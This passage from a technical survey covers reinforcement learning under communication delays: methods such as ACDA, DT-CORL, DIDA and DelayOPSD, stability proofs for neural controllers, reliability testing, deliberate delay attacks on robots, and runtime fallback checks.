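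To fill in a row, the agent has to predict the state in which the row's actions will start. That state depends on the actions the robot carries out in the meantime, some of which are in messages that haven't arrived yet. When the algorithm, Actor-Critic with Delay Adaptation (ACDA), computes the row for a delay of $k$ steps, it assumes that its previous messages also take $k$ steps. A learned model then steps through the actions the robot would carry out under this assumption and produces a vector that represents the probabilities of the possible future states. The policy uses this vector to choose its action. Once the robot has reported the actual delays, ACDA can reconstruct what happened during training and update the critic on undelayed states, as in BPQL.

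Wikman and colleagues tested ACDA on five simulated robots with 5% noise on the actions. Some delays came from recordings of a wireless network in a university library, and others came from a simulated queue whose delays fluctuate more from one message to the next. The table compares the best average returns of ACDA and BPQL, which always waited for the longest delay.

| Robot | ACDA, library network | BPQL, library network | ACDA, queue | BPQL, queue |
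|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,381 | 2,423 | 2,898 | 3,074 |
| Humanoid | 5,606 | 939 | 5,806 | 5,435 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,369 | 3,209 | 5,898 | 4,661 |
| Hopper | 3,203 | 2,825 | 3,123 | 3,036 |
| Walker2d | 4,425 | 995 | 4,562 | 3,548 |

ACDA has a much larger advantage on the recorded network, where successive delays tend to be similar and its guess is usually right. Part of this advantage comes from BPQL having to assume the worst-case delay. When Wikman and colleagues allowed the competing methods to assume shorter delays, ACDA still performed best in 15 of 25 combinations of robot and delay pattern.

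ACDA assumes that the delay changes slowly instead of staying fixed. A sudden spike in the delay makes its guess about earlier messages wrong, and no table of actions can respond to a disturbance that happens after the observation. The agents also trained on the same delay pattern used in the test, so the results don't show how well ACDA would work on an unfamiliar network.

### Learning from records without delay

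Many developers have plenty of records from a simulator or an older controller, but none with the delays of the new machine. These records are still enough to train a model to predict the current state from an old observation and the actions taken since. For a delay of eight steps, the input of one training example could be the state at step 100 and the actions from steps 100 to 107. The target is the state at step 108, which is already in the record.

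Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use such examples in DT-CORL, a method presented in *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization*. A transformer, a type of neural network for sequences, learns to predict every state between the last observation and the present, while a policy learns to choose actions for the predicted current state. Because neither can interact with the environment during training, a penalty keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones. In deployment, the agent stores its recent actions, predicts the current state and acts on that prediction.

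This directly tests delay mismatch, because the agent never trains with delay. The next table shows scores for training on records from a mixture of average and expert controllers, where 100 is expert performance without delay. CQL is a standard method for learning from records and here makes no allowance for delay. "Separate prediction" combines CQL with a transformer trained beforehand.

| Robot and method | 4 steps | 8 | 16 |
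|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, CQL | 7.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Hopper, CQL with separate prediction | 92.9 | 39.5 | 35.2 |
| Hopper, DT-CORL | 113.0 | 112.2 | 109.9 |
| Walker2d, CQL with separate prediction | 105.8 | 99.5 | 51.0 |
| Walker2d, DT-CORL | 112.1 | 112.0 | 118.1 |
| HalfCheetah, CQL with separate prediction | 22.7 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah, DT-CORL | 44.7 | 21.3 | 8.7 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, DT-CORL removed nearly all the harm from delays of up to 16 steps. Training the predictor and policy together evidently helped, since a version with a predictor trained beforehand averaged 68.3 on Hopper with a 16-step delay, compared with 98.5 for the full method.

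DT-CORL clearly failed on HalfCheetah, probably because its predictions were too inaccurate rather than because of the delay itself. BPQL, which was trained with the delay, kept most of its score on this robot at 25 steps. More data might help DT-CORL. With an eight-step delay and records from an average controller, its score rose from 9.8 with a quarter of the data to 15.3 with three quarters and 27.8 with all of it.

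Zhan and colleagues also tested delays that varied at random between one step and a maximum. On HalfCheetah with the average controller's records, the score was 38.4 with a maximum of 16 steps and 6.4 when the delay was always 16, evidently because fresher observations helped. In maze tasks, DT-CORL did well in the small mazes, but in the larger ones with a fixed delay it reached the goal in about 2% of runs or fewer. The other methods did little better there, so something besides delay made these mazes hard.

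The predictor also takes time to run, and a developer has to include this time in the delay that the predictor is meant to correct. Predicting up to 16 steps took the transformer about 22 milliseconds, slightly longer than one step of the cart-and-pole task. A diffusion model, which refines its prediction repeatedly, took 665 milliseconds. DT-CORL also requires the developer to know the delay, or at least its maximum, before training. The DT-CORL paper leaves unknown and changing delays to future work.

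Xia, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *DEER*, use undelayed records for only part of the training. They train a network to predict the states after an old observation and a sequence of actions of any length up to a maximum. They keep the part of the network that compresses its inputs into a fixed-length vector and discard the part that outputs the predictions. An ordinary SAC policy then learns to act on this vector in the delayed environment, so DEER makes training with delay easier but still requires it.

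Acting on the vector worked much better than acting on the predicted state. With a delay of four steps, a policy that used the predicted current state scored 2,703 on HalfCheetah and 382 on Walker2d, while DEER, which uses the vector, scored 5,781 and 4,119. A single predicted state doesn't show how uncertain the network is, but the vector may retain some of that information.

The choice of records also affected DEER's return on Walker2d. The return was 4,119 when most records came from random actions and a small number came from an expert. It fell to 415 with only random records and to 510 with only expert records. An agent that acts on old information makes mistakes that an expert wouldn't, so expert records alone may not cover the states it reaches. On Hopper, the three sets of records gave similar results.

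DEER's advantage over simpler methods varies. With a four-step delay, DEER achieved 0.28 of expert performance on HalfCheetah, 0.75 on Hopper and 0.80 on Walker2d, while SAC with the plain augmented state achieved 0.27, 0.78 and 0.78. DEER's advantage was larger on other robots and when observations went missing at random. It can handle different delays without changes to the network, but only up to the maximum it was built for, and its policy has experienced only the delays used in training.

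### An undelayed teacher for a delayed policy

A policy trained without delay already contains a good answer for every state it can see. Delayed Imitation with Dataset Aggregation (DIDA), by Liotet and colleagues, uses such a policy as the teacher of a delayed one:

1. Run the task in an undelayed simulator and store the recent states and actions.
2. At each step, build the augmented state that an agent with a delay of $d$ steps would have, and record the teacher's action for the true current state next to it.
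3. Train the student to choose the recorded action from the augmented state.
4. Repeat, with the teacher in control at first and the student taking over gradually.

Handing control to the student addresses compounding mistakes, because the teacher also provides the right action in states that the student reaches only through its own errors. DIDA also doesn't need an explicit model of how the environment changes.

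If several current states are possible, the student learns the average of the teacher's behaviour in those states, which isn't always the best delayed policy. Suppose a state is equally likely to be A or B, and the reward is 1 for naming it correctly, −10 for naming it wrongly and 0 for passing. The teacher sees the state and always names it correctly, so the student never learns to pass. It guesses and gets an average reward of −4.5, when passing would have given it 0. More imitation can't correct this, because the teacher never demonstrates passing.

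In Zhan's comparison, DIDA scored 0.90 on HalfCheetah at a delay of five steps but only 0.12 at 25 steps, where BPQL scored 0.87. On Humanoid, DIDA scored 0.08 even at five steps. DIDA requires a known, constant delay and access to an undelayed simulator, so it can't be trained directly on a machine whose observations always arrive late.

DelayOPSD, by Kim and colleagues, applies the idea to VLAs, using a copy of the model as the teacher. The delayed VLA first runs the task, and at each replanning step the program stores the old image, the actions the robot will carry out during the computation, and the image from the moment the new actions take effect. The teacher receives the later image. The student receives the old image and the stored actions, and learns to produce what the teacher would.

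These models start from random numbers and refine them into an action chunk in several steps. The student learns to match the teacher's refinements along the student's own path from random numbers to actions. At deployment, the student runs without any other network. For the simulated LIBERO tasks, Kim and colleagues collected 1,600 episodes for each delay from zero to ten steps and trained one student for all eleven delays.

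| Success rate (%) | No delay | 10 steps, unmodified | 10 steps, taught on demonstrations | 10 steps, DelayOPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 83.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 78.7 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 97.6 | 86.6 | 90.3 | 95.9 |

Training SmolVLA on its own delayed runs recovered 8.3 of the 13 lost points. Knowing the actions already under way contributed 2.6 of these points. Training on successful runs alone gave 74.4%, and adding all the failed runs raised this to 76.3%. Removing the failures from scenes that the model failed even without delay, where the teacher is itself unreliable, raised it further to 78.7%.

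Some of SmolVLA's remaining 4.7-point gap may be unavoidable. Kim and colleagues use the term "information floor" for the difference from the teacher that no student can remove. Like the performance lost to delay, this difference comes from what the student can't predict, so it is zero if the actions under way completely determine the later image.

On a real robot arm with a half-second delay, DelayOPSD raised the success rate from 46% to 62% after learning from 100 delayed runs. Each rate comes from 100 trials, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 2 to 30 percentage points. Most of the gain came from a drawer task, where success rose from 50% to 74%, while success on a basket task rose from 42% to 50%. When the arm paused to compute, it succeeded in 59% of trials but took 40.7 seconds per success instead of 29.5. The student was also trained further on demonstrations in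 this experiment, so some of its gain may be unrelated to delay.

DelayOPSD replaces a single training delay of zero with a list of constant delays. It needs new runs for every delay it must handle, and Kim and colleagues didn't test delays that change within an episode.

### Learning from rewards under the actual delay

A student that imitates its undelayed self is unlikely to become much better than that self. Zhu and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to improve a VLA's performance while the delay is present. Their method, Asynchronous RL with Intermediate Information (ARLI), leaves the VLA unchanged. It trains a small policy to choose the numbers that the VLA starts from and refines into a movement, since different starting numbers lead to different movements.

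The small policy can use a more recent observation than the rest of the VLA. Many VLAs process the images with a large network and then produce the actions with a smaller one. Only the smaller network needs the starting numbers, so the small policy can run when the large network has nearly finished, using a new observation of the robot. On Zhu and colleagues' robot, the whole computation took ten steps of about 17 milliseconds, but the second observation was only seven steps old when the new actions began. The small policy also receives the original observation and the actions already under way.

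ARLI was tested on three tasks with a two-armed robot: inserting a power connector, putting a shoe in a bag and positioning a bag. It raised the VLA's success rate from around 40% to nearly 100% after 100 to 125 episodes. This improvement comes from both better handling of the delay and more practice at the task, so it isn't comparable with DelayOPSD's gain of 16 points. A better comparison is the same reinforcement learning method without the additional information, which had difficulty reaching 80% on the connector and bag-positioning tasks in the same time and needed almost twice as long on the shoe task. Without the second observation, ARLI did about as well on two of the tasks but didn't reach a high success rate at positioning the bag.

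Zhu and colleagues also bound the loss that remains. Let $\omega_d$ be the most that the agent can lose by choosing its next chunk $d$ steps early instead of waiting for a current observation. For chunks of $k$ steps, the policy that standard Q-learning finds loses at most

$$\frac{\omega_d}{1-\gamma^{\,k-d}}$$

compared with the best policy that chooses chunks of the same length without delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, chunks of 20 steps and a delay of ten, this is about $10.5\,\omega_d$. The bound is small only if deciding early rarely matters, which is unlikely when people or moving objects can interfere. It also assumes that the delay is the same throughout training and use. A policy that ARLI has trained on one computer could therefore face a new mismatch if the developer moves it to a slower or faster one.

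## What can be guaranteed about delays that training did not include

Every remedy so far relies on delays that the developer measured, bounded or included in training. A robot can still meet other delays, for instance after a software update or on a busier network. A guarantee that it will cope with them has four parts:

- the set of delays that it covers
- the model of the world that it assumes
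- the property that it promises
- the confidence with which it promises it

The table describes two guarantees in these terms. The first is a mathematical proof about the drifting number, for a policy that corrects 60% of the error it observes. The second is based on 300 successful trials of a robot.

| | Proof for the drifting number | 300 trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | Constant delays of 0, 1 or 2 steps | The mix of delays in the trials |
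| Model | The equation of the system | None, but deployment has to resemble the trials |
| Property | Swings die out | The robot succeeds in at least 99% of episodes |
| Confidence | Certain, if the equation is right | 95% |

### Constant delays and changing delays

The proof in the table covers only constant delays, which is a serious restriction. The policy is stable at each of the three delays because its 60% is below the limit of 61.8% for a two-step delay, and the limits for shorter delays are higher. But suppose the delay keeps repeating the pattern 0, 1, 2, 2. Without noise, a number that starts at 1 then develops like this:

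| Step | Delay | Observed value | Correction | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.40 | −0.24 | −1.04 |

At step 4, the delay is zero again, so the agent observes −1.04 and the pattern repeats with the signs reversed. The swings grow by 4% every four steps and double in about 70 steps. A policy can be stable at every constant delay in a range and still become unstable when the delay changes within that range.

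According to *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026), one classical method for controlling robots remotely guarantees stability under a constant delay of any size by keeping the communication channel from adding energy to the system. The guarantee no longer holds when the delay varies at random, as it does on real networks.

### Stability proofs for neural networks

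Many stability proofs use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the balance point and positive everywhere else, and that falls over time, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. When the control loop includes a neural network, it is hard to check that this quantity falls from every state.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replaced the nonlinear units of the network with simple bounds. For example, many networks use the function $\tanh$. For inputs $\nu$ between −1 and 1, its graph lies between two straight lines with slopes 0.76 and 1, so it satisfies the quadratic constraint

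$$(\tanh\nu - 0.76\,\nu)(\nu - \tanh\nu) \ge 0$$

An optimisation program then searches for a Lyapunov function that decreases for every network within these bounds, including the real one. If the search succeeds, it gives a region of starting states from which the system is certain to reach its balance point. If it fails, the system may still be stable, because the bounds allow networks that behave worse than the real one.

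The theory of Yin and colleagues can include a time delay, which they describe with a similar constraint on the delayed signal. Their pendulum example, which used a reinforcement learning policy with two layers of 32 units, had no delay.

Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, adapted this method to delays to compare it with their own. On a system with three state variables, the adapted method certified a delay of 0.07 seconds but not 0.7 seconds. Their own method took less than a tenth of a millisecond to certify constant delays of any length. It works only for positive systems, in which quantities that start at zero or above, such as the water levels in connected tanks, never become negative.

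It may seem surprising that an unstable system can tolerate any delay. The equation explains why:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = A_0\,x(t) + A_1\,x(t-\tau) + B\,\Phi(C\,x(t-\tau))$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network, and the matrix $C$ selects what the network observes. In the example, $A_0$, the part that acts without delay, is stable by itself. The instability comes from $A_1$, whose effect is $\tau$ seconds late. The network's correction is late by the same amount, so it can cancel that effect at any delay. The method's conditions can hold only if $A_0$ is stable, so they exclude a balancing robot, whose lean starts to grow immediately. Wafi's condition for arbitrary constant delays also excludes it.

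Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, call Montazeri and Siami's work the only notable earlier attempt at such guarantees for neural networks with delay. Zhou and colleagues trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together for lines of vehicles, drone formations and small power grids. Their proof requires an agent's Lyapunov function to fall only when its current value is not much smaller than the recent values for the agent and its neighbours.

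Zhou and colleagues checked this condition on a grid of possible histories, with a safety margin for the histories between grid points. When they checked all histories directly, no case had finished after five hours, so they stopped. The check finished once they considered only histories the system could reach and reused one Lyapunov function for identical agents. It then covered up to 50 agents and delays of up to five steps.

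But in these systems only the messages between agents are late. Each agent senses its own state and acts without delay, so the result doesn't cover a single robot with old information about itself. It also applies only to controllers trained together with their certificates, so a developer can't directly use it to certify an existing policy.

*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) addresses a related problem, verifying stability when the controller receives sensor readings at irregular intervals. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) gives a condition that certifies a disk margin, a tolerance for changes in both the strength and the phase of a signal. This margin alone doesn't establish a tolerable delay, because any delay shifts the phase of sufficiently fast oscillations by more than the margin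 allows. The developer would also have to prove that the loop hardly responds to those oscillations.

Some proofs cover both a neural network and a delay, but they apply to small systems or to groups of similar agents with known equations. None of them covers a walking robot or a VLA.

### Planning for the worst case

A robust MDP replaces the transition probabilities $P$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return in the worst case:

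$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P)$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted return. If the set contained the effects of every possible delay, the solution would guarantee a minimum return at all of them. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an introduction to these models.

Most work uses rectangular sets, which *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) defines as sets where the worst-case probabilities for one state and action are unrelated to those for any other. An algorithm can then find the best policy efficiently, and this policy needs no memory. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément and Si, 2024) points out that without such a restriction, even finding the worst case for a single policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every such problem. The best policy may also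 need the whole history.

Delay doesn't fit a rectangular set well, because what the agent observes next depends on its earlier actions. In the drifting system without delay, the next observation is the current observation plus the current correction and noise. A one-step delay replaces the current correction with the previous one. A model whose state is only the latest observation doesn't include that previous correction, so if corrections can range from −1 to 1, a set that covers the delay has to allow for any previous correction in that range.

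In the worst case, this unrecorded correction always pushes the number further from zero. The agent's current action then has no influence on its next observation. Since corrections also reduce the reward, the best robust policy is never to correct anything.

The worst case can't happen, because the agent chose the previous correction itself. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism more generally, that the imagined opponent often has too much freedom and can violate natural constraints of the environment. The paper also describes a weaker opponent that can't react to the agent's current action, but that doesn't help here, because the opponent only needs to know whether the number is above or below zero.

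A developer can remove this problem by adding the agent's recent actions to the state. But a rectangular uncertainty set still allows the delay to change at every step in the most harmful way, so the policy is optimized for changes that may never happen. Assuming one constant, unknown delay across all states would be more realistic, but it links the transition probabilities of different states, so the set is no longer rectangular.

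### Treating delay as an observation error

A certificate can also bound the error that a delay causes without modeling the delay itself. If the state changes by at most $v$ per second, an observation $\tau$ seconds old is wrong by at most $v\tau$. A policy that acts correctly despite any error up to $\varepsilon$ therefore tolerates any delay up to $\varepsilon/v$. This holds even if the delay varies, because the bound depends only on the age of each observation.

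The bound can be useful when changes are slow. Suppose a robot arm is certain to set a bowl down correctly if it misjudges the plate's position by no more than 3 centimetres. If the plate moves at no more than 0.1 metres per second, the arm can tolerate a delay of up to 300 milliseconds.

For the pole on the cart, the bound soon becomes useless. One push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second, so an observation $d$ steps old can be wrong by about $0.29\,d$ radians per second, ignoring gravity. Suppose a push to the right is correct whenever the pole is falling to the right, and the agent observes it falling that way at 0.3 radians per second. The bound guarantees that the push is correct if the observation is one step old, but not if it is two steps old, because the error can then reach 0.58 radians per second and the pole may already be moving to the left.

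| Delay | Possible angular velocity now | Is a push to the right certain to be correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.30 | Yes |
| 1 step | 0.01 to 0.59 | Yes, barely |
| 2 steps | −0.28 to 0.88 | No |

With a two-step delay (40 milliseconds), the pole could be falling either way, so the bound can't certify any action. If the pole is nearly still, this is true even with a one-step delay.

The bound is this loose because it treats the agent's own pushes as unknown. If the agent uses them to predict the present state, the certificate has to cover only the prediction error, which is often much smaller than $v\tau$. But the developer must also prove a limit on that error, which can be hard for a learned model.

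### What testing can establish

Testing needs no equations and works for any policy. If a policy fails each trial with probability $p$, it passes all $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $n = 300$, this falls below 5% when $p$ exceeds about 1%. A developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the policy succeeds at least 99% of the time.

| Reliability to establish at 95% confidence | Trials needed, all successful |
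|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

One failure in 300 trials lowers the reliability the test can establish to about 98.4%. The trials also have to be independent, so 300 runs from the same starting position on the same afternoon provide less evidence than 300 independent runs.

The result applies only to the delays and conditions in the test. If the delay varies between trials, the test establishes an average success rate, which can be high even if one delay is dangerous. Suppose one delay occurs in one trial out of 200 and always makes the robot fall. The average failure rate is 0.5%, and 300 trials have a 22% chance of including no failure.

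The developer can instead test each delay separately. Establishing 99% reliability at each of eleven delays, with 95% confidence in all eleven results together, takes about 540 trials per delay without a failure, or nearly 6,000 in total. These results would not establish reliability at a delay of twelve steps if the longest delay tested was ten. In Chen and colleagues' task with a deadline, the best possible policy loses no reward at one delay but loses half of it at the next.

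Recorded delays make a test more realistic but limit it to the network that produced them. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) tested agents with delays measured on 5G hardware. In most tasks, these varying delays were barely more harmful than fixed ones. The exceptions were swinging up a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and hopping, all of which involve balance. The recordings came from ordinary operation, so the test provides little evidence about a faulty network or one under attack.

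### One observation, two correct actions

If the best action for a given observation differs between two delays, no policy that uses only the latest observation can be best at both.

In the alternating-light example, a policy that names the observed state with probability $q$, and the opposite state otherwise, scores $q$ without delay and $1-q$ with a one-step delay. Its worst-case score is therefore at most 50%, reached at $q = 1/2$. More training or a larger network can't raise this limit, because the policy's input doesn't show whether the observation is delayed.

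The policy could be given more information, such as timestamps, memory or its rewards. Memory of past observations doesn't help with the light, but an agent that receives its rewards promptly can guess once and see whether it was right. If the delay stays constant, it then answers correctly for the rest of the episode, so it loses only half a point on average from not knowing the delay.

Few tasks let an agent identify the delay with so little loss. In the drifting system, an agent could make a correction of size $a$ and check whether the next observation has changed by about that much. If the delay is equally likely to be zero or one step, noise makes the agent guess wrong after one check 31% of the time for $a = 1$ and 2.3% for $a = 4$. But the larger correction alone adds 16 to the cost, and it moves the number away from where it should be. The agent could instead make several small corrections,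 but it would then act for longer without knowing the delay.

Chen and colleagues analyse how much an agent loses when it has to learn a whole task under delay. They measure regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy for the same delay. For any learning algorithm and a constant delay of $D$ steps, there is a task in which the expected regret over $K$ episodes is at least

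$$\frac{H\sqrt{DSAK}}{72\sqrt{2}}$$

With $H = 100$ steps per episode, a delay of five steps, $S = 10$ states, $A = 2$ actions and 10,000 episodes, the agent loses at least 982 points, about as much as it could earn in ten perfect episodes. A proven upper bound also implies that the average loss per episode approaches zero as the agent continues to learn.

An agent that already knows the task and only has to identify the delay might lose much less. But even a small loss can be unacceptable if it includes a fall that breaks the robot. The agent also has to identify the delay again whenever it changes. A policy with memory can therefore learn to perform well under many delays, but the performance that can be guaranteed in the first moments at a new delay depends on how much time the task allows for mistakes.

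### When someone delays messages on purpose

An attacker who controls part of a network can also delay messages without reading or changing them, so encryption and digital signatures don't prevent the attack.

In the drifting system, stability can depend on how the delays are chosen. The policy that corrects 60% of the error is stable, with an average cost of 3.70, if each delay is drawn independently from 0, 1 and 2 steps with equal probability. But an attacker limited to the same three delays can make the cost grow without limit by repeating the pattern 0, 1, 2, 2. Ten repetitions in a row would enlarge the swings by about half, but the chance that 40 successive random delays match them is about 1 in $10^{19}$. Tests with random delays would therefore almost never reveal the instability.

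More trials don't help, because the attacker's delays don't come from the test distribution. Some theoretical guarantees don't cover such delays either. Chen and colleagues allow delays to be random and to depend on the current state and action, but they require the delay, given these, to be independent of what happens next. An attacker who watches the robot before releasing a message can violate that assumption.

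Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested attacks that delay the reward signal for a limited time while an agent learns by Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action. The attacker tries either to teach the agent a particular policy or just to make it perform badly. Attacks meant just to harm performance were extremely effective, and even crude ones greatly reduced the agent's reward.

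Sarkar and colleagues found that an attacker can do harm by delaying rewards even when a defence ensures that the agent never uses them out of order. The algorithm then credits a reward to a later action than the one that earned it.

These experiments show that an attacker can effectively attack a learning agent using delay alone. They don't measure how late observations affect a finished policy. For that case, a developer needs either a proof that covers arbitrary changes in the delay or a test in which an opponent searches for harmful delay patterns. The bound $v\tau$ also holds under attack, as long as $\tau$ has an upper limit.

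### Checks while the robot runs

A robot can enforce such a limit itself by refusing to act on observations that are too old. A basic version of this protection works as follows:

1. The sensor attaches the time of measurement to each observation.
2. Before the policy acts, a small program on the robot calculates the observation's age.
3. If the age is within the range for which the developer has evidence, the policy keeps control.
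4. If the age exceeds the limit, or no observation arrives in time, the program switches to a fallback, such as braking or a simpler controller.
5. The policy regains control only after observations have arrived on time for a while, so that the robot doesn't keep switching back and forth.

The timestamps give an observation's correct age only if the sensor's clock and the robot's clock agree. If the sensor's clock runs 50 milliseconds ahead of the robot's, an observation that is 60 milliseconds old appears to be only 10 milliseconds old. An attacker who can alter timestamps could create the same error, so the timestamps need protection against tampering.

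A time limit doesn't prevent the delay from varying in harmful ways below the limit. In the drifting system, a limit of two steps would still allow the destabilising pattern. The policy therefore has to be safe for every sequence of delays that passes the check.

One way to achieve this is to let the network choose only among settings that a proof already covers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Gain Tuning in Control of Teleoperation Manipulators* (2026) applies this idea to a robot arm that copies the movements of an arm held by a human operator. The network adjusts the stiffness $K$ that pulls the two arms towards the same position and the damping $B$ that slows them down. With $l$ for the local arm and $r$ for the remote one, the settings always have to satisfy

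$$4B_lB_r \ge (T_l^* + T_r^*)^2K_lK_r + \varepsilon$$

where $T_l^*$ and $T_r^*$ are the longest possible delays in the two directions and $\varepsilon$ is a small safety margin. If both delays are at most 0.1 seconds and both arms use the same settings, $B$ has to be at least slightly more than $0.1K$. With delays of up to 0.2 seconds, it has to be twice as large. The delays may vary as long as they stay below these limits. The analysis also assumes that the operator and the objects the robot touches don't keep adding energy to the system.

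A safety filter is more general. It checks each action that the policy proposes and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot within safe limits. Alves Neto rates the safety guarantees of methods with explicit constraints, including such filters, as strong, and lists none for augmented states, memory, prediction or delay randomisation. But an ordinary filter also relies on observations, and if these are old, it may allow an action that is no longer safe. The developer can correct this by widening the safety margin by the distance the robot may have moved since the observation.

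The fallback has to be safe even when it starts late, because the robot has already moved since its last valid observation. Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop. If the last observation showed a wall 0.5 metres away, braking after 0.2 seconds without a new observation stops the robot after 0.45 metres. With a time limit of 0.3 seconds, it would need 0.55 metres and hit the wall. The time the brakes take to respond shortens the acceptable limit further.

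Stopping isn't always safe, since a balancing robot falls if its motors switch off and a car that halts on a motorway is in danger. Such machines need a fallback that can keep controlling them, ideally with sensors that don't depend on the slow network. The fallback must choose safe actions as well as be available in time. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, for example, a default policy fills the gap between decisions when one layer of the neural network needs more than one step to compute, but that policy could still choose a dangerous action.

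An attacker can also trigger the fallback by holding back every message. A delivery robot would then stand still until the attack ended, which may be acceptable. A drone that hovers as its fallback would eventually run out of battery, so it needs a way to land without the missing messages.
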